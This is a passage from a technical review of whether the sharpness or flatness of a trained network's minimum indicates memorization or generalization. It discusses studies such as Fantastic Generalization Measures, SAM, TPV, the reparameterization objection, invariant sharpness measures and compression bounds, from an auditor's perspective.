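Changing the batch size also affects more than sharpness. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that small-batch training moved the weights farther from their starting point. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes later experiments in which large batches lowered accuracy because they allowed fewer weight updates. Adjusting the number of updates removed the difference completely. The sharp networks may therefore have generalized worse because of how they were trained, with sharpness as a side effect.

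### Comparing thousands of networks

Varying one setting cannot separate these explanations, so Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues varied seven settings in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They chose three values for each and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, 2,187 in all. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise differences in final loss could have predicted generalization.

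They compared more than 40 measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of all network pairs that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Guessing would give 0, and a score of 0.5 means that the measure orders three quarters of the pairs correctly.

Sharpness measures did best overall. To compute them, Jiang and colleagues looked for the largest disturbance that kept training error at or below 10%. The smaller that disturbance, the sharper the network. This is equivalent to finding where a sensitivity curve reaches a fixed height. The table gives the correlation with the generalization gap for two versions of sharpness, both of which disturb large weights more than small ones. The first seven rows compare networks that differ in only one setting.

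| Setting varied | Worst-case disturbance | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.490 |
| Dropout rate | 0.148 | −0.215 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.505 |
| Depth (number of layers) | 0.824 | 0.896 |
| Training algorithm | 0.297 | 0.186 |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 0.741 | 0.147 |
| Width (units per layer) | 0.269 | 0.195 |
| All networks together | 0.484 | 0.365 |

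The worst-case version ordered about 74% of all pairs correctly, and random noise about 68%. These results are useful but far from enough to judge a single network. Random noise is the version closest to an auditor's test, but its overall result is less impressive than it looks, because a measure based only on a network's depth, and otherwise random, would do about as well. Jiang and colleagues calculated that such a measure would score 0.362 overall. Across the separate settings, however, it would average only 0.11, compared with 0.315 for random noise.

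In the dropout row, where networks differed only in dropout rate, those more sensitive to random noise tended to have smaller generalization gaps. This counts against the idea that fragile networks are the ones that memorized.

Jiang and colleagues also warned against testing measures on networks trained with different fractions of random labels, because results from such an artificial set may not hold for ordinary networks. This warning applies to the shuffled-label experiments of Morcos and colleagues.

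A measure can predict generalization well on average but fail badly for particular changes of setting. For *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of networks. They grouped the pairs by the exact change of setting, such as going from three layers to four with everything else the same, and discarded groups in which the difference in generalization was too small to distinguish from chance. For each of the 24 measures, there was at least one change for which it always predicted the wrong direction.

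One flatness measure correctly predicted the effect of going from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than a coin flip even on average, although Jiang and colleagues had found their highest correlations when varying depth. The two studies used different ranges of settings, and most of the earlier networks used dropout while the later ones did not. Most measures did correctly predict the effect of a larger training set.

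A measure's single worst failure matters because an auditor usually has one network to judge and may not know whether the measure works in that network's situation. Judging a measure by that failure alone is still harsh, since a test that works in 90% of situations could be valuable.

### Larger networks and the effect of the learning rate

These networks were small and convolutional. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied Transformers, including 56 image classifiers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of regularization (techniques meant to discourage overfitting) and data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping). They used a measure of worst-case sharpness that rescaling the weights does not affect. Its correlation with test error was either close to zero or negative, meaning that sharper networks did better. In several experiments, sharper networks also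 did consistently better on images from a different source than the training data.

They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, which made the task fairly easy for sharpness, but they deliberately left out comparisons between networks trained on different amounts of mislabeled data. Their result is strong evidence against using sharpness to rank ordinary networks, but it leaves open whether sharpness can detect heavy memorization.

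What sharpness did track was training settings such as the learning rate. There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose the weights are a distance $d$ from a minimum, in a direction with curvature $\lambda$. The slope there is $\lambda d$, so a training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to

$$d - \eta\lambda d = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,d.$$

If the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weights farther from it. So training on the full dataset with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 cannot settle at a minimum with an eigenvalue above 200, and at 0.1 the limit is 20. A sharpness test therefore partly measures the learning rate used in training.

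In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) trained networks of several kinds at many learning rates. Above a critical rate, further increases made the final network flatter but its weights larger. Test error was often lowest at an intermediate learning rate. In those cases, the flattest network did not have the lowest test error, even though the networks differed only in learning rate.

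### Training a network to be flat

If flatness causes good generalization, training for it should help. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is a training method built on this idea. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, lowers the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of them:

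$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon).$$

Finding the exact maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ on a batch of examples.
2. Move uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $w + \rho\, g/\|g\|$. If $g$ is $(3, 4)$ and $\rho$ is 0.05, the two weights move by 0.03 and 0.04.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

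Each SAM step requires two gradient calculations, while ordinary training needs one. To make the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues allowed the ordinary networks twice as many passes through the data. SAM still cut the test error of a wide residual network with basic augmentation from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100.

SAM also handled mislabeled training data about as well as methods designed for that purpose. We would expect this if memorizing a wrong label required a sharp minimum, although SAM could make memorization harder for other reasons.

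To tell whether SAM makes the finished network flatter, we have to measure the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training. Better test accuracy does not show that the network is flatter. SAM's training procedure does not guarantee it either, because each step controls the loss at only one nearby point, found by moving the weights uphill along the current batch's gradient.

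### Sharper networks that generalize better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, measured sharpness in 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of regularization. They made ten runs for each kind, using the same ten sets of starting weights and data orderings. One of their sharpness scores is the average change in loss over 100 small random disturbances of the weights, divided by a constant. Another, relative flatness, combines the final layer's weights with its Hessian so that rescaling whole layers does not change the score. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper network.

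| Training method | Test accuracy | Generalization gap (points) | Random-disturbance score | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0% | 28.1 | 0.000014 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.000058 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 0.19 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 0.13 | 4,971 |

The network with the largest gap was the flattest on both scores. The random-disturbance score, which is close to a weight-noise test, was roughly 10,000 times higher for the two best networks. Using sensitivity as a sign of memorization would have ranked these four networks almost backwards. SAM alone also made the network sharper, though there were exceptions. On a harder image dataset, for example, it made the network slightly flatter and raised its accuracy.

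Part of the difference may come from how completely each network fitted its training data. After a network classifies every training image correctly, the usual classification loss keeps falling as the network grows more confident. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that sharpness falls toward zero with it. Adding the gap to the test accuracy gives training accuracies of 100% for the first two networks, 99.0% with augmentation and 97.7% with augmentation and SAM. The augmented networks could look sharp mainly because they were less certain about the training images. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping all their networks at the same loss. An auditor who compares finished networks would need a similar correction.

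A smaller experiment avoids much of the difficulty, because every network in it fitted its training data perfectly. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a small network to separate 100 points lying on two circles, one inside the other. Randomizing more of the labels made the trained network sharper, as the memorization argument predicts. Moving the circles closer together while keeping the labels correct also made it sharper, even though it still classified every test point correctly. They concluded that sharpness reflects how tight and intricate the boundary between the classes has to be. Random labels require a very intricate boundary, and they gave far higher values of relative flatness than moving the circles did. So in this task, only an extreme score was a sign of memorization.

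The amount of training data has a similar double effect. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured the volume of a minimum, which is the size of the region around the trained weights where training loss stays below a threshold. They moved the weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far the weights could go in each before the loss reached the threshold. A small volume corresponds to a sharp minimum.

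They trained one set of networks on 60 MNIST images and another on all 60,000, then measured the volume for both using the loss on the same 60 images. The networks trained on 60 images had much larger volumes but reached only 67.5% test accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the others. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10. The volumes differ because many more settings of the weights fit 60 images than fit all 60,000.

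Adding mislabeled images equal to about 3% of the training set was also enough to noticeably reduce the volume, and they reduced it more than the same number of correctly labeled images did. So a sharp minimum can mean that a network learned from a lot of good data or that it memorized errors, and measuring sharpness on a fixed set of examples doesn't show which.

A single network can become sharper as it stops relying on memorization. In modular arithmetic, networks often fit the training sums early but start to answer new ones correctly only after much longer training. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 passes to 5,000, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose dramatically, while the volume of the minimum shrank steadily. The final network had learned a simple rule but was sensitive to changes in its weights, which conflicts with the description-length argument's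 treatment of simplicity and flatness as nearly the same thing.

### One training recipe or several

When Fan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and varied the batch size, flatter minima still had better test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had found. SAM also gave larger volumes and better accuracy in their experiments, contrary to most of the scores Mason-Williams and colleagues recorded. SAM's effect on sharpness therefore seems to depend on the measure and the task.

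Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared different sets of networks. A recipe here means the combination of architecture, training data and training method. Within one recipe, sharper networks may generalize worse, while a change of recipe may make all the networks sharper and better at generalizing. Suppose that three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and generalization gaps of 26, 28 and 30 points, and three trained with augmentation have sharpness 11, 12 and 13 and gaps of 6, 8 and 10. The rank correlation between sharpness and gap is 1 within each group. Across all six networks it is −0.2, because the sharper network has the larger gap in only 6 of the 15 pairs.

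Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 240 networks per architecture on CIFAR-10 with several batch sizes and learning rates. Flatter networks had clearly smaller generalization gaps among those trained without regularization, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. So a correlation within one training recipe need not hold within another, let alone when comparing networks across recipes.

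An auditor often doesn't know a model's training recipe, because the developer may not disclose the learning rate, the augmentation or the amount of data. Each of these can change sharpness by more than memorization does. Of the evidence so far, only the correlations among networks trained with the same recipe support reading sharpness as a sign of poor generalization, and to use them an auditor needs other networks from that recipe.

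### How far the outputs move on seen and unseen inputs

All of these measures depend on the loss, and therefore on labels. Arpit (2025), in *TPV*, proposed a measure that needs only inputs. Test prediction variance is the average squared change in the network's output when its weights move:

$$\mathrm{TPV} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}\big[(f(x; w+\delta) - f(x; w))^2\big],$$

where $f(x; w)$ is the output for input $x$ with weights $w$. For a small disturbance, the output changes by about $J(x)\delta$, where $J(x)$ lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. Squaring this and averaging gives

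$$\mathrm{TPV} \approx \mathrm{Tr}(H_{\text{eff}}\,C), \qquad H_{\text{eff}} = \mathbb{E}_x[J(x)^\top J(x)], \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_\delta[\delta\delta^\top].$$

The first matrix describes how strongly the outputs depend on the weights, and the second describes the disturbance. If every weight receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula becomes $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{\text{eff}})$. If the loss is half the squared error and the network fits its training data exactly, $H_{\text{eff}}$ computed on the training inputs is the Hessian of the loss, and TPV is twice the expected rise in loss.

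The formula can also be used to compare different kinds of weight perturbation. Rounding weights to a grid with steps of size $s$ produces errors with a variance of about $s^2/12$, provided the errors are independent and evenly spread. Quantizing weights to steps of 0.1 should therefore change the outputs about as much as adding weight noise with $\sigma = 0.029$.

Arpit tested whether TPV predicts test loss by retraining copies of each network on slightly altered target outputs and measuring how much their predictions changed. On artificial data and CIFAR-100, wider networks had both lower TPV and lower test loss. On ImageNet, networks that generalized better also typically had lower TPV. The correlation is encouraging, but the first two experiments varied only width, which may have lowered TPV and test loss independently.

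The more important finding for audits is that TPV was nearly the same on training inputs as on test inputs. This held across 324 combinations of artificial dataset, architecture and type of disturbance, with values spanning more than five orders of magnitude. The match was just as close for networks with large generalization gaps as for those with small ones, and it also held on CIFAR-10. Arpit proved that the two values converge for very wide networks and large samples, but in the experiments the match held even for networks one unit wide.

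Because of this match, training inputs are enough to estimate how steady a model's predictions will be on new inputs, but it is also harder to tell seen examples from unseen ones. Suppose an auditor suspects that a set of test questions leaked into the training data. They add a little noise to the weights and compare how far the outputs move on those questions and on fresh ones from the same source. If the match holds, the average movement will be about the same whether or not the network trained on the questions.

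Bringing in the labels does not help much while the noise is small. Let $e$ be the network's error on an example, so that the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$. Noise changes the output by $J\delta$, and the average loss becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(e + J\delta)^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(J\delta)^2],$$

because the cross term averages to zero. The rise does not depend on $e$. A memorized example starts with a lower loss than an unseen one, but if the outputs move equally far, both losses rise by the same amount.

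With the usual loss for classification, the rise can differ between memorized and unseen examples because the network's confidence differs, but an auditor could measure that confidence without perturbing the weights. For two classes, the rise is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to one of them. This product is 0.0099 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.21 at 0.70. Networks tend to be more confident on examples they trained on. If the underlying output moved by the same amount for both, a memorized example at 0.99 would look about 21 times *more* robust than an unseen one at 0.70.

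This reasoning applies only to small disturbances. The match no longer held when Arpit altered the targets enough to move the networks far from their original weights, and the ablation tests of Morcos and colleagues disturbed networks much more. The original networks in the artificial-data experiments had also trained on clean targets, so a network that has memorized random labels might behave differently.

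An average can also hide individual examples. If 1% of the training inputs had three times the usual prediction variance, the average over the training set would rise by only 2%. The plots in *TPV* mark a band of 50% around exact equality, so a few memorized examples with unusually high variance could easily go unnoticed.

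## The same function with different weights: the reparameterization objection

Many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function, and some are far more sensitive to noise than others. Moving from one setting to another is called reparameterization. It changes none of the network's outputs, so it doesn't change the generalization gap, the sense of memorization used here. If a sharpness score changes under reparameterization, it must be measuring something other than the gap.

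### The argument and its smallest example

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) turned this into an objection to most definitions of flatness. Their argument has four steps:

1. How well a network generalizes depends only on the function it computes.
2. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative sums into zero and pass on positive ones unchanged. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's weights by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged.
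3. The same step divides the first layer's curvatures by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the second layer's by $\alpha^2$. Any minimum with some curvature therefore has an equivalent whose largest Hessian eigenvalue, and whose trace, exceed any chosen number.
4. So given any two networks, someone can make the one that generalizes better the sharper of the two, without changing what either of them computes.

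It follows that the sharpness of a set of weights cannot by itself determine how well the network generalizes.

A network with two weights is enough to see this. Let $f(x) = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{relu}(w_1 x)$, trained on the single point $x = 1$, $y = 1$ with half the squared error as its loss. Any two positive weights whose product is 1 fit the point perfectly, and at such a minimum

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1 w_2 \\ w_1 w_2 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{tr}(H) = w_1^2 + w_2^2.$$

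The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every $x$, but most sensitivity scores differ between them:

| Score | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Average rise in loss, noise of 0.1 on each weight | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Average rise in loss, noise of 10% of each weight | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Noise of 0.1 is small compared with a weight of 1 or 10, but it is as large as the second network's smaller weight and often nearly cancels it.

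Dinh and colleagues showed that other definitions of flatness fail too. If flatness is the volume of the connected region where the loss stays close to its minimum, then every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is infinitely flat, because the region extends without end along weight settings that compute the same function. The worst-case rise in loss fails because rescaling can shrink a layer's weights until a tiny disturbance can set them all to zero. Ignoring a few large eigenvalues doesn't help much either, since rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once in deeper networks. They could not find a similar problem for a version of the worst-case measure that searches only a random subset of directions.

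*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes two basic symmetries, rescaling each hidden unit separately and reordering the units. Reordering doesn't cause a problem here, because it only reorders the rows and columns of the Hessian.

The objection affects some perturbations more than others. Rounding to a grid with steps of 0.25 leaves the weights (1, 1) unchanged but turns (10, 0.1) into (10, 0), a network that outputs zero for every input. Pruning the smallest weights across a whole network is also sensitive to rescaling, because dividing a layer's weights by 10 makes them more likely to be removed. But deleting the hidden unit has the same effect on both networks, so rescaling cannot change the ablation curves that Morcos and colleagues measured.

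### Noise in proportion to each weight

The last row of the table shows the simplest repair. If each weight receives noise in proportion to its own size, the disturbed network's output at $x = 1$ is

$$w_1(1 + \sigma\varepsilon_1)\, w_2(1 + \sigma\varepsilon_2) = w_1 w_2\,(1 + \sigma\varepsilon_1)(1 + \sigma\varepsilon_2)$$

as long as the first factor stays positive. Only the product $w_1 w_2$ matters, so the two networks have the same sensitivity curve at every noise level. For small noise, the average rise in loss becomes $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2 H_{ii}$, and the sum is 2 for both networks.

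Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) defined the worst-case version of this idea, adaptive sharpness, in *ASAM*. It measures the length of a perturbation relative to the weights, and they proved that rescaling cannot change it. They also compared networks that differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout rate. The rank correlation with the generalization gap was 0.174 for ordinary worst-case sharpness and 0.636 for the adaptive version. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, which directly affects the size of the weights, using the adaptive version raised the correlation from −0.297 to 0.534. Among those that differed only in dropout rate, it lowered the correlation from 0.102 to −0.092.

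Keskar and colleagues' measure already partly corrected for reparameterization, because it allowed larger changes to larger weights. By that measure, the second network in the example is about nine times as sharp as the first, instead of 50 times.

One drawback of proportional noise is that it never disturbs a weight that is exactly zero. Kwon and colleagues also added a small constant to the scaling for numerical stability, which makes the invariance only approximate. They noted that sharpness can depend on shifts in the biases, and that removing this dependence requires noise of constant size on the biases.

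Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that adaptive sharpness is invariant to the main rescalings in residual networks and approximately invariant to those in Transformers. It still depends on the scale of the final outputs. Doubling every class score doesn't change the predicted classes, but it makes the network more confident and changes its adaptive sharpness. Dividing the scores by their spread before computing the loss removes this dependence.

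*A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that Transformers have symmetries other than rescaling. A Transformer computes how much attention one token pays to another by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, entry by entry and adding up the results. Rotating both lists by the same angle leaves the total unchanged. Suppose, for simplicity, that these numbers are themselves the weights and that both lists are (1, 0). The total is 1, and adding 10% noise to each weight gives it a variance of about 0.02. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both lists are (0.71, 0.71) and the total is still 1, but the variance is 0.01. Plain noise does the opposite, in that its effect changes under rescaling but not under rotation.

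### Repairs that use more of the network's structure

Relative flatness, which Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, looks at one layer at a time. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations entering a layer with weights $W$, then

$$W(\phi(x) + A\phi(x)) = (W + WA)\,\phi(x),$$

so disturbing the activations with a matrix $A$ is the same as disturbing the weights by $WA$. The measure combines the layer's weights with its Hessian:

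$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'}\rangle\, \mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

where $w_s$ is the list of weights into output $s$ of the layer and $H_{s,s'}$ is the part of the Hessian for outputs $s$ and $s'$. For the second layer of the two-weight network, $\kappa = w_2^2 \cdot w_1^2 = 1$ for both settings. Relative flatness survives rescaling of layers and units as well as rotations of the activations.

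It covers only a single layer, and its link to generalization requires that the training data be representative and that inputs with similar activations have the same label. The theory does not cover networks trained on random labels, the clearest case of memorization, because random labels break the second assumption.

A third repair measures distance with the Fisher information matrix $G$, which describes how strongly a small change in the weights affects the network's predicted probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as $\mathrm{tr}(G^{-1}H)$. At a minimum of the loss, a smooth change of weights with Jacobian $J$ (the matrix of its first derivatives) transforms $G$ and $H$ in the same way, to $J^{-\top}GJ^{-1}$ and $J^{-\top}HJ^{-1}$. The Jacobian factors cancel in the trace, so any smooth,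 invertible reparameterization, including a rotation, leaves the score unchanged.

This guarantee is broader than those of proportional noise and relative flatness, but nobody can compute the score exactly for a large network. For the 7.8 million weights of Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, $G$ would have about 61 trillion entries. Ahmed and colleagues kept only the diagonal and added a constant to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. They acknowledge that the resulting score is only approximately invariant. They tested this approximation, which lacks the full guarantee, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where it tracked generalization better than the ordinary trace did.

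*Monge SAM* (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025) adds that the Fisher matrix requires a model that predicts probabilities, and that keeping only the diagonal discards the correlations between weights. Its substitute takes less computation and defines distance using the gradient of the loss. At a minimum, however, the gradient is zero and the method reduces to ordinary SAM, so it would not remove the difference between the two example networks.

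The entropy-based score of Zhang and colleagues depends only on how even the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian are. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies them all by the same factor, so the score stays the same. With the smooth activation functions common in Transformers, this holds only approximately. Rescaling a single unit can also change the score. If two units each contribute a curvature of 1, doubling the weights into one of them and halving the weights out of it changes the curvatures to 0.25 and 1, which are less even.

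*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) handles the general case by treating all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point and measuring curvature there. If the network fits its training data exactly, this curvature limits how much its output can change when the training inputs change slightly. Under further assumptions about how well the training data cover the possible inputs, it also limits the generalization gap. But the curvature still depends on how one chooses to measure distances between these points.

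### Invariance is necessary but not enough

If a score is meant to measure a property of the function, it has to be the same for all weights that compute that function. But this condition is easy to meet, since giving every network a score of 7 would satisfy it.

Real proposals can come close to this. Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues (2024), in *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms*, use nearly the same two-weight example and point out that rescaling changes the trace of the Hessian but not its determinant, the product of its eigenvalues. But in this example the determinant is zero at every minimum. Their method uses the product of only the nonzero eigenvalues, which here gives 2 and 100.01 again.

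Fisher sharpness has a similar problem when the loss is squared error. Once a network fits its training data exactly, $G$ and $H$ are equal on those data. The score then counts only the directions in which moving the weights changes the outputs, regardless of what the network has memorized.

Even among informative scores, which one works depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a linear model whose coefficients are each the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. Both are invariant. The coefficients (3, 0, 0) have an average-case sharpness of 3 and a worst-case sharpness of 3, while (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) have 4.5 and 1.5. The first model is therefore flatter by the average-case score, and the second is flatter by the worst-case score. The sum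 is the better guide if only a few inputs matter and the maximum is better if many do, but an auditor usually doesn't know which is the case.

The weak results for Transformers in the same study already used a sharpness measure that does not change when weights are rescaled, and its other experiments were no more encouraging. Fifty copies of the language model BERT were fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. Their error rates on one set of unusual sentence pairs ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04. Among 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, sharpness correlated strongly with test error when the networks used the same data augmentation. Across all the networks, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. Removing the effect of rescaling therefore does not solve the problem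 of comparing networks trained with different recipes.

### Does flatness cause generalization?

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used interventions to test whether flatness helps networks generalize or merely accompanies generalization, because a correlation cannot settle this. They first studied delayed generalization in a small Transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Their measure of relative flatness, where high values mean sharpness, stayed high while the network was memorizing and dropped steeply when it began to generalize. Fan and colleagues saw the opposite in modular arithmetic, where the region of low loss around the weights shrank, but they measured the whole network without the scaling used in relative flatness.

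Next, they trained networks with a reward for sharpness and later removed it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on held-out images stayed low until they removed the reward after 200 passes through the data, and then rose. The sharpness score fell from 2,210 just before they removed the reward to 1.9 at the end of training. When they kept the reward throughout training, accuracy ended at around 60%, compared with about 78% at best. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 38% and 43%. They concluded that relative flatness is necessary for generalization, provided the data are representative and similar inputs share labels.

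There are other possible explanations. Han and colleagues also added standard regularization after removing the reward, which helped the recovery. And they did not reward relative flatness itself, because it is expensive to compute. They used an upper bound, which for one example is

$$B = \|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Big).$$

Here $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in the last layer, $\|h\|^2$ is the sum of the squared activations entering it, and $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The last factor is largest when all classes have the same predicted probability. Rewarding a high $B$ therefore discourages confident predictions, which could hurt accuracy for reasons unrelated to flatness.

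Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a more basic flaw in $B$. Classifiers usually turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same list of numbers to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally, without changing the probabilities or the exact relative flatness, but it can make $B$ grow without limit.

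For example, a two-class model might have a single activation of 1 and last-layer weights of 1 and −1. The squared weights add up to 2. Adding 10 to both weights gives 11 and 9, whose squares add up to 202. The predictions stay the same, but $B$ becomes 101 times as large.

The correction is to subtract the average of the classes' weights before computing the bound:

$$B_{\text{centred}} = \|W - \mathbf{1}\bar{w}^\top\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Big),$$

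where $\bar{w}$ is that average and $\mathbf{1}\bar{w}^\top$ repeats it for every class. In the example, 11 and 9 have an average of 10, so centring restores 1 and −1. The centred score is the smallest value that $B$ takes under any such shift, and it is still an upper bound on relative flatness.

To see whether the flaw affects training, Opazo made 45 pairs of networks. The two networks in a pair computed the same function, but a shift made $B$ 100 times as large in one as in the other. Both then took one identical training step that included the reward. Ten pairs came from each of four sources: addition, multiplication, subtraction and a last layer trained on fixed CIFAR-10 features. The other five pairs were complete CIFAR-10 networks.

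With the original reward, the two networks in every pair computed different functions after that single step. For the five complete CIFAR-10 networks, at least one predicted probability differed by 0.99 or more. With the centred reward, the two networks in each pair still computed the same function to within rounding error. The effect of the original reward therefore depends partly on which of the equivalent sets of weights is used to represent the function.

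This does not refute Han and colleagues' observation. In Opazo's long CIFAR-10 runs, networks with the original reward were on average 10.6 points less accurate than matched networks without it, and they gained 11.9 points after the reward was removed and some training settings changed on schedule. The delayed generalization was less consistent. Of five runs, three memorized the training data without falling ten points behind on test data, and two fell behind without memorizing. The centred reward produced the full pattern in one of five runs for one variant and two of five for another. So the reward suppresses accuracy, but the experiments do not settle whether relative flatness itself is necessary.

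In a test that bears directly on using such a score as a diagnosis, Opazo trained five pairs of networks on modular addition and kept $B$ about 100 times higher in one network of each pair by changing only the irrelevant shift. In every pair, both networks began to generalize at exactly the same time.

### How much this matters in ordinary training

A common reply is that networks trained in practice don't have weights like (10, 0.1). *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls the counterexamples pathological and argues that the sharpness found in practice correlates strongly with test error. Dinh and colleagues themselves acknowledged that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalized well tended to be flatter.

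Some direct evidence supports the reply. In Opazo's five complete CIFAR-10 networks, the original score began only 10 to 12% above the centred one, and weight decay then brought the two together. Weight decay also discourages uneven scaling. In the two-weight example, the trace is the sum of squared weights that weight decay penalizes, so weight decay favors (1, 1), the flattest of the equivalent settings.

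But less extreme differences can matter too. Kwon and colleagues compared networks produced by ordinary training, and adjusting for the size of the weights still raised the rank correlation from 0.174 to 0.636. Statisticians often set the weights of one class to zero and express the others relative to it. Opazo proved that this convention doubles $B$ on average, compared with the centred form.

The strength of the reply depends on what the score is used for. Opazo correctly argues that a guarantee fails even if large shifts are rare, since one counterexample refutes it. But a diagnostic test only has to be right often enough, so it matters how often ordinary training produces misleading weights.

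The reply is therefore fairly strong when an auditor compares models that share a training recipe and storage format, and whose makers had no reason to alter the weights. Large differences in scaling are then unlikely, and proportional noise removes much of any remaining difference. The reparameterization objection is a minor worry in this case, though the auditor still needs suitable comparison models.

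A developer who wants to pass the test can rescale the weights after training, which takes seconds and doesn't change any of the network's answers. In a plain ReLU network, rescaling can increase the measured sharpness without limit but can reduce it only so far. For example, no equivalent of the two-weight network has a trace below 2. Batch normalization removes this lower limit. If it follows a layer, multiplying the layer's weights by 1,000 leaves the function practically unchanged, and noise of a fixed size added to those weights then has about a thousandth of its former effect on the outputs.

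Proportional noise counters that trick but not the rotation of queries and keys. Rescaling doesn't affect unit ablation, but a developer could copy a unit into an idle one and halve the outgoing weights of both. The network would still compute the same function, but deleting either copy would remove only half of the original unit's contribution.

As one defense, the auditor can convert every model to a standard form before the test, for instance by balancing the scale of successive layers and centring the last one. This works only for the symmetries the auditor knows about. The auditor can also check the score by randomly rescaling, shifting and rotating a single model's weights, each time confirming that the outputs stay the same and recomputing the score. If the score varies as much across these versions of one model as it does between models, it cannot support a finding about any of them.

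## What compression bounds prove about robust and fragile networks

Correlations between robustness and generalization depend on which networks one compares. Compression bounds avoid this problem because they are theorems. With high probability over the choice of training set, a network with a short enough description has a small generalization gap. A network that tolerates errors in its weights can sometimes be described more briefly, so robustness can sometimes help guarantee that the gap is small.

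### Tolerance and description length

Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and rounding it to steps of 1/8 does no harm. The range holds 16 steps, so recording the weight takes 4 bits. If the network tolerates only steps of 1/1024, the range holds 2,048 steps and recording the weight takes 11 bits. Halving the step size adds one bit per weight.

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) traces this idea to two papers from the 1990s. Hinton and van Camp trained networks with four hidden units to minimize their error plus the number of bits needed to describe their noisy weights, but did not calculate any guarantee about new data from a short description. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that the weights in a sharp minimum need high precision, and searched for minima surrounded by a large region of similar, equally accurate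 classifiers.

### The bound for a k-bit description

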